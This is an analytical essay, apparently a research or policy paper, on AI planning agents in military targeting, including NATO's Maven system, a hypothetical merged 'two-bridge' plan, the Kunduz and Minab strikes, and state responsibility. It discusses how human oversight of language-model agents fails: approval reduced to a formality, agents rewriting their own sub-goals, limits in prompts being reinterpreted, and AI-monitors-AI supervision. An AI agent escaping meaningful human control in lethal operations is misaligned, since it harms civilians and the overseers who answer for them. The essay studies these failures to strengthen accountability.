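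SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* gives the fullest public account of the safeguards. David told the magazine that NATO owns its data, keeps it on its own servers and controls every software update. This should at least make it possible to find out who approved a change to the orchestrator. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, said the system uses file tags to enforce national caveats on data. If a country marks an image "not for targeting", its tag can keep it out of the targeting workflows, so staff cannot use it there by mistake. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system also complies with STANAG 4774 and 4778, NATO's standards for labelling data and attaching the labels securely.

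Automatic tags are more reliable than a tired officer's memory. But they limit only the use of data, not of forces, and in the two-bridge plan they could even do harm. Suppose A marks its convoy routes "not for targeting" because it does not want its logistics data to support attacks. If the estimator runs inside the targeting workflow, the tag blocks the information that the north bridge is closed, which is the best reason not to attack, and the estimator's figure stays at 2.

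Restrictions can also get lost when software rewrites information. A language model might describe a restricted image as "light civilian traffic on the south bridge", and that description needs the same tag as the image. Lubecke described tags bound to data objects but did not say whether new text inherits them.

He also said that machines have to talk directly to one another and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the outcome of a fight. The principle on governability requires "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, a word vague enough to allow this. But in the two-bridge case, a person might not know when to get involved, because every program appears to be working normally.

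NATO's announcements of the purchase and of the system's full capability mention neither the six principles nor the review board. The project leaders may well have assessed Maven against the principles, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did or what they found. In early 2026 Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO deputy commander, told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

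### Different national standards

The allies also have their own rules under the shared principles. Britain's are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. It requires "appropriate human oversight", according to the article in The Cove comparing the standards of Australia's partners. Wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. The United States instead requires appropriate levels of human judgment.

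Britain has also created offices to support its rules. An ethics panel has advised the Ministry of Defence and challenged its policies since 2021, and a group of Responsible AI Senior Officers published a progress report, *Laying the Groundwork* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2025). If A were Britain, an investigator could ask these officers how the ministry had approved the route planner, but they would have no obvious reason to know how a NATO headquarters had merged the planner's output with B's.

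The Cove calls the British, American and NATO standards "siblings" because the same rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution underlie all of them. They differ mainly in the procedures, training and audits they imply. "Siblings" is a fair description of the law, but the two-bridge plan fails because of its procedures. One ally might think it enough for an officer to monitor a planner and be able to stop it, while another expects an officer to assess every output. The headquarters could easily assume that both allies had done the more demanding check.

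Australia is not a NATO member, but it fights alongside several countries that are. According to an article in The Cove, Australian commanders in practice follow whichever standard their partner has built into the targeting tool. In the article's scenario, a commander has to ask a legal officer over the radio, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?"

The article proposes that the legal officer should always ask whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, regardless of the tool's standard. It also suggests flagging recommendations that come from a partner. A flag would not stop a strike, but it would require better records and could trigger a review afterwards. A second officer might also have to approve some of these strikes. These procedures would help B, which fires the guns, to question an estimate it did not make. They would do little for A, which receives no recommendation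 to strike and has no reason to call its lawyer about a supply column.

### Compatible systems and unassigned responsibility

The best argument for shared principles is that they let allies trust and connect each other's systems. In 2024 Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, said his team had worked with NATO on a version of the team's AI checklist based on the alliance's principles. The NATO version is not public. He told a conference, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (2024), that if two countries' approval processes match, one may not need to repeat the other's certification. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that building responsibility into systems from the start could give NATO and the European Union a common baseline.

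Applying NATO's AI principles to a shared plan depends on the allies continuing to agree about what the principles mean. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says that the United States, in competing with China, has "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would follow the shared principles. Some now want other suppliers as well. France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, and the Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. If a plan passed between rival systems, parts of its record might end up in each.

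Kliman (2026) writes in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* that the United States and its allies still lack a foundational standard for military AI, even though NATO has had principles since 2021. He wants standards for specific uses and suggests starting with those further from combat, such as logistics. This makes diplomatic sense because the allies disagree most about targeting. But A's route planner is a logistics tool. If the allies approved such tools under lighter rules, they could overlook the part of the plan that sent civilians onto the south bridge.

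Critics who find the principles too general to assign responsibility are more convincing here, because A, B and the headquarters can all satisfy the wording without anyone checking the combined plan. Mutual certification could add to the danger by encouraging allies to connect more planners while each tests only its own. NATO could reply that it wrote the principles as a foundation for more detailed practices. For the two-bridge plan, the missing detail is fairly small: which officer, from which country, must ask for a new civilian estimate when one ally's movements affect another ally's target.

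## What human judgment over a merged plan requires

Assigning an officer to request a new civilian estimate helps only if that officer can tell when one is needed. Approval similarly depends on what the commander knows about the plan. The commander of the two-bridge plan read a summary that left out the closed bridge, so it is unclear exactly what the commander judged.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the idea of meaningful human control. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons. In 2013 Moyes called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and to define meaningful human control over "individual attacks". The group said little about what would make control meaningful.

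Five years later, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which Wood quotes. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. That understanding includes plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.

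Suppose the commander sees only three ranked options, each with a time, an expected military result and a number of civilians at risk. The most important moral reason is that the strike must not kill an excessive number of civilians. The software responds to that reason up to a point, because the fires planner would have rejected the strike if the estimate had been 60. But closing a bridge changes how many civilians are at risk, and the software does not respond to that change. The commander cannot discover this from the list, which would have looked the same if the orchestrator had requested a new estimate and it had still been 2. To verify tracking, somebody has to change a fact, such as a road closure, and see whether the options change.

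Tracing fails too, though less obviously. The commander understood what 2 or 60 deaths would mean but didn't know how old the figure was. The integrator's engineer understood the merge but had never heard of the town. The condition allows for more than one person, but even together the two don't seem to have had the necessary understanding, because neither knew that the evacuees would be on the south bridge.

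Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and a colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous comes to visit. The thermostat cannot take account of the colleague's health, but it is still under Wood's control, and any failure is his. Likewise, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses it criminally. On this view, the commander may have controlled the planning software but used it carelessly. However, the thermostat example is convincing largely because everyone can predict what a thermostat will do. Wood himself requires users to know a system well enough to predict its results reasonably well, and few commanders know an orchestrator that well.

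### The argument from initiative and interpretation

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues more radically that some AI agents leave people so little to judge that their later approval is little more than a formality. The argument covers agents that are built on large language models and used in lethal operations for intelligence analysis, battle management or data fusion (combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture). Davidovic accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control.

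Four features make these agents attractive. They can act without going back to the operator, so an agent that is unsure about a target can direct another sensor at it. They can interpret unstructured material, such as a patrol's report of "a small convoy" that does not quite match the drone video. They pursue goals by writing their own sub-goals and reordering them when the situation changes. They also keep updating their memory, so an agent might raise its assessment of a threat because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush.

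Davidovic argues that each advantage also moves authority from people to software. This authority includes the right and duty to form the beliefs on which an attack depends, and the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. An engineer may write a rule about when the agent must consult a person, but a language model interprets it. Sub-goals can reshape the commander's intent. Because of its memory, an agent may treat two situations differently even though they look identical to a person, who then cannot tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

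The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. At a minimum, human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
2. What a force hits, and why, depends heavily on how someone selected and combined the intelligence.
3. When language-model agents do that work, they take over the initiative and the interpretation.
4. Human judgment is then no longer a key part of the explanation, so the minimum is not met.

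Davidovic's first step is to look for a minimum that people could all accept, though they want human judgment in war for different reasons, such as safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. As in ordinary use, "explanation" here means whatever we would mention first if asked why something happened.

One objection is that a person still makes the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the sequence leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Davidovic answers the objection with an example in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his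 alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission mainly explains the mistake. The commander's approval in the two-bridge plan was also necessary for the attack, and had a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, but for Davidovic being necessary is not enough.

Another objection is that people already exercised their judgment when they designed and tested the agents. Davidovic thinks that judgment is too far from the result, because once the agents have rewritten the sub-goals, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain the result. Live supervision doesn't help much either, because no person could follow so many small decisions, and a second AI system would have to watch the first. The human supervisor would then be judging whether the second system works rather than whether to attack a bridge.

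The two-bridge plan supports much of this, but also shows that the answer depends on what one is trying to explain. Human judgment is central to explaining why the force hit the enemy vehicles, since the commander wanted to hit them, but it plays little part in explaining why 60 civilians died rather than 2.

The prosecutor example is also a weaker objection to human approval than it seems. In that example a person selects what the prosecutor sees, and the natural remedy is to give the prosecutor the whole file. The example shows only that a decision based on a badly selected file is poor; a better file may still be possible. Davidovic therefore has to rely on the claim that nobody can inspect the agents' choices well enough in time. That is plausible for an agent that interprets thousands of reports an hour. It is much less plausible for a rule that cancels every civilian estimate when a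 nearby road closes, because engineers could write that rule in ordinary code.

Davidovic recommends that language models not be allowed to interpret some parts of the orchestration. She thinks a ban on these agents might be right in an ideal world but is unrealistic. Instead, she wants new ways to test and oversee them, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the result. She calls approval that has no real effect "window-dressing" and warns that it distracts from better protections.

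### Judgment in advance

Wood thinks a person can control a weapon that nobody is watching, provided the person made the right choices before releasing it. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. For example, if an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, a commander can restrict it to night-time and to areas away from building sites, limit its range and make it switch off after an hour. Every armoured vehicle it then hits in the chosen area results from what the commander wanted. Wood calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system.

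Wood gives AI decision support as the archetype of the opposite, a "will-offloading" system. The recommendation comes first and influences everything the person thinks afterwards, and people who trust the software more than themselves start to defer to it. Good design and training can reduce the problem, but Wood's argument is no defence of a commander who picks from ranked options. If Wood is right, a commander may even have more control over an unsupervised weapon with narrow limits than over a plan they personally approved.

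A commander could still use AI planners as Wood prefers by setting limits before they start, such as a ban on any strike near a road that has closed since the last civilian estimate. Wood's argument then depends on a competent commander acting in good faith, software that does not learn in the field, and a limit that keeps its meaning when the orchestrator divides up the mission. Davidovic would doubt the last condition. Wood has the better case if the limit is in fixed code that blocks the firing order, but Davidovic does if it is a sentence in a prompt.

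*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more formal way to decide in advance. Commanders would sign "advance control directives" for autonomous systems that will act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for people to follow. These would be like the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The commander would first work through possible situations in a simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The simulation would slow down a system that makes a thousand decisions a minute and speed up one that drifts across an ocean for weeks. The signed directive would set out the permitted missions and conditions, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must record.

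The medical comparison is most useful for judging what information a commander needs. A patient's signature means little if the doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt holds that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information has likewise not chosen freely enough to be morally responsible. By that standard, the integrator's failure to report its test results would undermine any directive the commander of the two-bridge plan had signed.

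Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and the patient has rarely discussed the choices that arise. Battle plans have the same problem. Devitt answers that people can limit a machine's functions and that, unlike a patient, it will not change its mind. This answer is more convincing for a torpedo with a fixed program than for an agent that revises its goals and remembers earlier missions. A commander could also sign one directive for the route planner and another for the fires planner, and 60 people could die even though both planners comply. Devitt notes in passing that forces need models of what happens when several systems overlap. For AI planners, the directive should mainly address that overlap.

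Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) share Devitt's title, *Meaningful Human Command*, but object to the word "control". They think it implies machines with little autonomy and a commander who micromanages them, which is not how good armies treat people. Under mission command, an approach that began in the Prussian army and is now NATO's command philosophy, commanders state their intent, the result they want and the risk they accept. Subordinates then work out how to achieve that result. A general who lets a captain choose the route has not abandoned judgment.

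This is a good point about generals, but it depends on how their captains act. Mission command relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and a duty to show initiative. A captain who closed the north bridge might well have asked, without being ordered to, where the evacuees would go. The route planner did not check, because that was not part of its task. Hepworth and colleagues recognize this difficulty. They compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and mark several "Yes and No", depending on the context. Their approach would cover AI planners only if the software could apply a commander's intent well enough to detect when a permitted action would defeat that intent.

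### How long a review takes

Under all three replies, the commander has less to decide when approving the plan, but somebody still has to check that the finished plan respects the commander's limits. A plan with n tasks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of tasks to check. A 40-task plan has 780 pairs, so one officer spending 30 seconds on each would need 6.5 hours.

Six officers could divide the pairs and finish in 65 minutes, but none of them would have reviewed the whole plan. Checking every group of three tasks would take one officer another 82 hours. The plan may also change during the review. Each time the software revises one task, 39 pairs must be checked again, which takes about 20 minutes. Forty revisions would add 13 hours.

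Reported targeting volumes suggest how little time may be available for human judgment. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of her reporting, the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS found that Manson's source for the fivefold gain in speed was an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which used to run part of Maven. The figure of 5,000 may therefore depend on one unnamed person. It also measures how many targets the system can process, not how many the force attacks.

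Figures for actual strikes are smaller but better documented. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, stated in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose authenticated, that US forces had used AI to help deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war. Manson cautioned in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that hitting a thousand targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI". *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) cites an earlier case from Manson's book, in which a US Army corps using Maven passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a single day.

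| Volume | What it counts | Average time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 267 in a day | Possible targets passed to Ukraine | 5 minutes 24 seconds |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets struck in Iran | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 1,000 in a day | Targets Maven could process before language models | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 in a day | Targets Maven could process with language models | 17 seconds |

These averages do not show how long anyone looked at a target, because many people work at once and some targets had been on file for years. CSIS cites an assessment that the same corps, with a targeting cell of about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people each work 12 hours, they have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or just under 3 minutes for each of 5,000, which might be enough to check a picture of a missile launcher.

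The cell has far too little time to check how each attack affects every other. A thousand targets form 499,500 pairs, and at 30 seconds a pair the cell would need more than 17 days. Most of those pairs are too far apart to matter. If only 1 percent matter, checking them would take about 42 person-hours, which 20 people could finish in an afternoon if they knew which pairs to check. With 5,000 targets, checking even 1 percent of the pairs would take the cell more than four days.

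Defenders of Maven can reply that the old way of working left even less time for thought. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time getting data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is possible if staffs spend the time they save on scrutiny, but they can also spend it on more targets. Manson thinks the opportunity to verify and cross-check is shrinking. She told Hendrix that people had been present at six points in the decision cycle used by Maven's developers, and that computers were replacing them at three and reducing them to supervisors at a fourth. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, before the language models arrived.

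### Checking only what the software flags

Software can save time by picking out the interactions that look dangerous. If it flags 39 of the 780 pairs in a 40-task plan, an officer can examine those in 20 minutes instead of spending 6.5 hours on all 780. For large plans, this may be the only practical method.

Which dangers are flagged depends on the rule used. A rule about recent road closures would catch the two-bridge problem, which a rule about units sharing a road would miss, but somebody has to think of the closure rule beforehand. A language model could search for dangers that nobody had listed, but it might overlook the same things as the planners, and a person would then be relying on one agent's interpretation to check another's.

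People and software can also miss the same thing. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise in which US Army students and a generative AI system considered how to respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the AI raised Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Having the students and the AI check each other's work would probably not have revealed the omission.

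The interactions that the software misses are hard for the reviewing officer to notice. Suppose 10 of the 780 pairs are dangerous and the software flags 9 of them, along with 30 harmless ones. An officer who examines only the flagged pairs will find nine real problems and may conclude that the software works well, but nothing on the screen will point to the tenth. The officer could look for it by examining 50 of the 741 unflagged pairs at random, which would take 25 minutes, but the chance of finding it would be less than 7 percent.

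Random checks are still worth doing, because over 100 similar plans they would find about seven missed dangers. The force would learn that its flags were unreliable and could improve the rule. But this helps the people who maintain the software much more than the commander approving a particular plan that morning.

### How well people check machines

Even a well-designed review depends on the reviewer's willingness to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off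 among the most knowledgeable. If officers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course. But the participants were members of the public identifying single objects, a much simpler task than judging how the parts of a plan fit together.

A wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 was more like actual staff work. One team could use Donovan, a planning tool from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of earlier experiments, the organizers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw about 30 minutes into play, and one member still answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the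 delay in correcting the plan.

They fairly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It comes from one team, and they do not report how often teams without AI cling to bad plans, as human staffs certainly do. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would probably handle resource limits better. Reviewers would not necessarily improve, since people get less practice at catching errors when errors are rare. People do not always defer to the AI, however. In the cyber-attack exercise, the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation.

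Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described approving Maven's detections in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that a targeter who did this had started out as a sceptic and could see little of why the software had picked each target. These accounts show that such approvals happen, but not how many of them were wrong. Quick approval can be reasonable if the detections are easy to verify, but the habit is dangerous if it carries over to merged plans, where the important error may not be visible on the screen.

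### What the commander must see and be able to change

The commander's approval of the two-bridge plan could have counted as judgment about its civilian harm if the screen had shown one more line beside the figure of 2: "Estimated at 04:00. North bridge closes at 05:00. Not recalculated." The commander did not need to understand the language model or read 780 comparisons. More generally, a commander needs to see when each important figure was produced, the assumptions behind it, and which later changes affect those assumptions. The screen should also show which interactions the software checked and which it did not, since an empty list of warnings could otherwise mean either that the software found no problems or that it did not check for them.

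The commander also needs some information about the options the software discarded, such as a slower plan that would save lives. If the software showed its ranking rule and the best rejected option with fewer expected civilian deaths, the commander could disagree with the rule. Before relying on the software, the commander should know how often merges went wrong in tests.

Besides seeing the plan, a commander should be able to change one part of it, such as the time of the strike or the closure of the bridge, and have the software merge the plan again. A commander who can only accept or reject a whole option has little way to explore it. Making changes is useful even when the first version is sound. If the commander reopens the north bridge on the screen and the civilian figure for the south bridge stays the same, they learn that the figure may not take the roads into account. They can then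 order a new estimate. They must also have time to wait for it, and the authority to let the enemy vehicles go if it does not arrive.

It would help if commanders recorded their own limits before looking at the software's options. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking a problem through before consulting AI, though their wargame suggests that consulting it late is not enough by itself. A written limit of 10 civilian deaths, for example, gives the commander something to compare with the recommendation. The limit does not protect against a wrong casualty estimate, so the estimate's age and assumptions also matter.

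A force could test whether its commanders exercise judgment under these conditions by planting a stale estimate in some of the merged plans during exercises and counting how many of those plans the commanders question. If they approve 19 out of 20 flawed plans, the approval step is not protecting civilians, regardless of what the procedure requires. The force could then give commanders more time, change the display or reduce the number of plans, and test again.

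Sometimes a person will have only 17 seconds to review a plan. That may be enough to confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but not to assess how forty tasks affect each other. Someone then has to exercise that judgment beforehand by setting limits, and the record should name that person as well as the officer who approved the plan.

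## What investigations and state responsibility can settle

On the original facts of the two-bridge plan, probably nobody committed a crime. The families of the 60 dead may still want to know what happened, and they may need money. They could turn to a military investigation, a claim against the state whose artillery fired, or a lawsuit against the integrator. No public case of this kind involves several AI planners. But the US military has investigated strikes where many people and systems each contributed an error, and two of these cases show what victims can expect.

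### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. AI planners played no part in the attack. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region, published a redacted investigation report the following April.

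Afghan troops had asked for a strike on an intelligence headquarters the Taliban had seized. The gunship took off more than an hour early to answer an emergency call, so its crew left without a full briefing or the list of places they must not strike. The link that could have delivered the list in flight then failed. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away, where their sensors were less accurate and the target's coordinates led them to an empty field. They looked for a nearby building that matched a spoken description of the headquarters and settled on the hospital.

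The strike could still have been stopped. When the aircraft moved closer, its instruments pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead. The ground commander who authorized the strike could not see the target. A minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the firing had ended by the time officers understood the mistake.

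The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They found no war crime, because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Commanders disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that ranged from retraining to removal from command. The United States made what it called condolence payments, giving families $6,000 for each death and injured people $3,000 each. It also set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Central Command told crews to load essential information into their aircraft before take-off, which addressed one of the causes.

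MSF asked for an outside investigation by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created by Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it. The families therefore received a fairly full account of the errors, but it came from the organisation that had made them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The United States has acknowledged that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, but as of July it had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

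In March the military began a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by KEYT said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

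The public therefore knows about the causes mostly from unnamed officials. They agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes the most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation. Walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Before the war, the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such teams help commanders check that a target is military (WBHM, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*).

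Accounts of the software's role differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they considered a common human one. Bloomberg's sources later listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes. They said staff had used Maven to compress hours of target vetting into minutes, and some had expected it to flag the old intelligence. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said the target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". These accounts can be partly reconciled, because the wrong record was older than Maven's language models and haste may have removed the last chances to correct it. But deciding who was at fault depends heavily on whether the software gave no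 warning or people ignored one, and only the unreleased evidence is likely to settle that. No public evidence shows that several AI planners wrote the plan.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. Anthropic's Claude was one of the models used with Maven at the time of the strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. If a supplier cannot find out what its model contributed, a victim's lawyer is unlikely to find out without a court order.

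The Minab strike may have been a crime. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a US war crime, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It also rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. However, forces can aim at a building without knowing that children are in it, and the crime the mission identified was an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America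 of War Crimes in Iran*.

In both strikes, someone in the US military already had the information that could have prevented the deaths. The headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list, and the analyst had recorded the school. The two-bridge plan fails in a similar way, because the estimate is in one program and the road closure is in another.

The military has this information but may not look for it. A Just Security article on the Minab investigation describes research showing that signals from senior commanders can affect how widely investigators look and what they conclude. Investigators examining the two-bridge plan could stop at the targeting officer and never ask the integrator for its tests.

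### What a state answers for

A state can be responsible under international law even if no officer is guilty. The main statement of the rules is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

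Attribution to the state is easy in the two-bridge case. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which contains almost the same rule. The state is responsible even if software wrote the plan, because an officer approved it and soldiers fired the guns. The integrator's own conduct is harder to attribute, since a state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only when the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.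 But the families don't need to prove that the state is responsible for the integrator's conduct if the state's artillery killed their relatives.

Proving a breach is harder. Under the Commission's articles, whether a breach requires fault depends on the rule allegedly broken. The commander expected only 2 deaths, so the state would argue that the attack was proportionate and that an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts is not a breach. Just Security describes the legal consequences of a strike based on wrong intelligence as a problem that military lawyers face in every armed conflict.

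The families' lawyers would do better to rely on the duty to take feasible precautions. A tribunal could ask whether the organisation could feasibly have checked the estimate against the closure, and it would not need to find one person who knew about both. This is the greatest advantage of state responsibility over criminal law for a plan with many authors. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch similarly argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

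The state might reply that there was no time for a new estimate before the vehicles crossed at 06:00. That would be a reasonable defence if the enemy had caused the time pressure. But in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot create time pressure by choosing a fast AI system and then use that pressure to excuse missing precautions. A tribunal would need to know whether the commander lacked time because of the vehicles or because the headquarters had scheduled hundreds of other plans for that morning.

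A state that has committed a breach owes full reparation. It must restore what it can, compensate for losses that money can measure, and offer satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or apology, for what remains. It may also have to give assurances that the breach won't happen again. For the two-bridge plan, a good assurance would be a commitment to adopt the missing rule on stale estimates.

### When another state helped

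In the alliance version of the plan, country A closes the north bridge and country B strikes the south one. B is responsible for its artillery, but if the battery was under NATO command, B and NATO could dispute which of them controlled the attack closely enough to be responsible. A's responsibility depends on article 16 of the Commission's articles, under which a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. According to the Commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend its help to facilitate the act.

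A knew that its column needed a bridge but did not know about the strike, so it would almost certainly not be responsible for assistance. If A's liaison officer had received the merged plan, which showed the closure, the strike and the age of the estimate, A would find it harder to deny knowing the circumstances, though it could still say that it only wanted to move supplies. Awkwardly, an ally could therefore reduce its legal risk by seeing less of the plan. A might separately have breached its duty of constant care when it diverted the evacuees. If both countries were responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state could claim against either, as long as it did not recover more than its loss.

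Knowledge also matters in the Minab case because the United States and Israel were fighting the war together. Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that nobody had discussed or cross-checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand. If so, it would be difficult to hold Israel responsible for assisting this strike.

### Getting a claim heard

Reparation is normally owed to another state, so the families would depend on their own government to claim it. That government may prefer to stay on good terms with the attacker. Afghanistan relied on American troops in 2015 and brought no international claim over Kunduz.

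A government willing to sue still needs a court with jurisdiction, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only with their consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and in 2018 it moved to end a treaty under which Iran had sued it there. Cases can also be slow. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999, and the court did not set compensation until 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people.

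Foreign courts usually cannot hear such claims either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting its courts hear claims about crimes by German forces in the Second World War. American law allows some suits against the US government for negligence, but excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. Judges may also treat an attack as a political question they have no authority to decide. Even a case that gets past these barriers can fail if the government persuades the judge that the evidence is a state secret.

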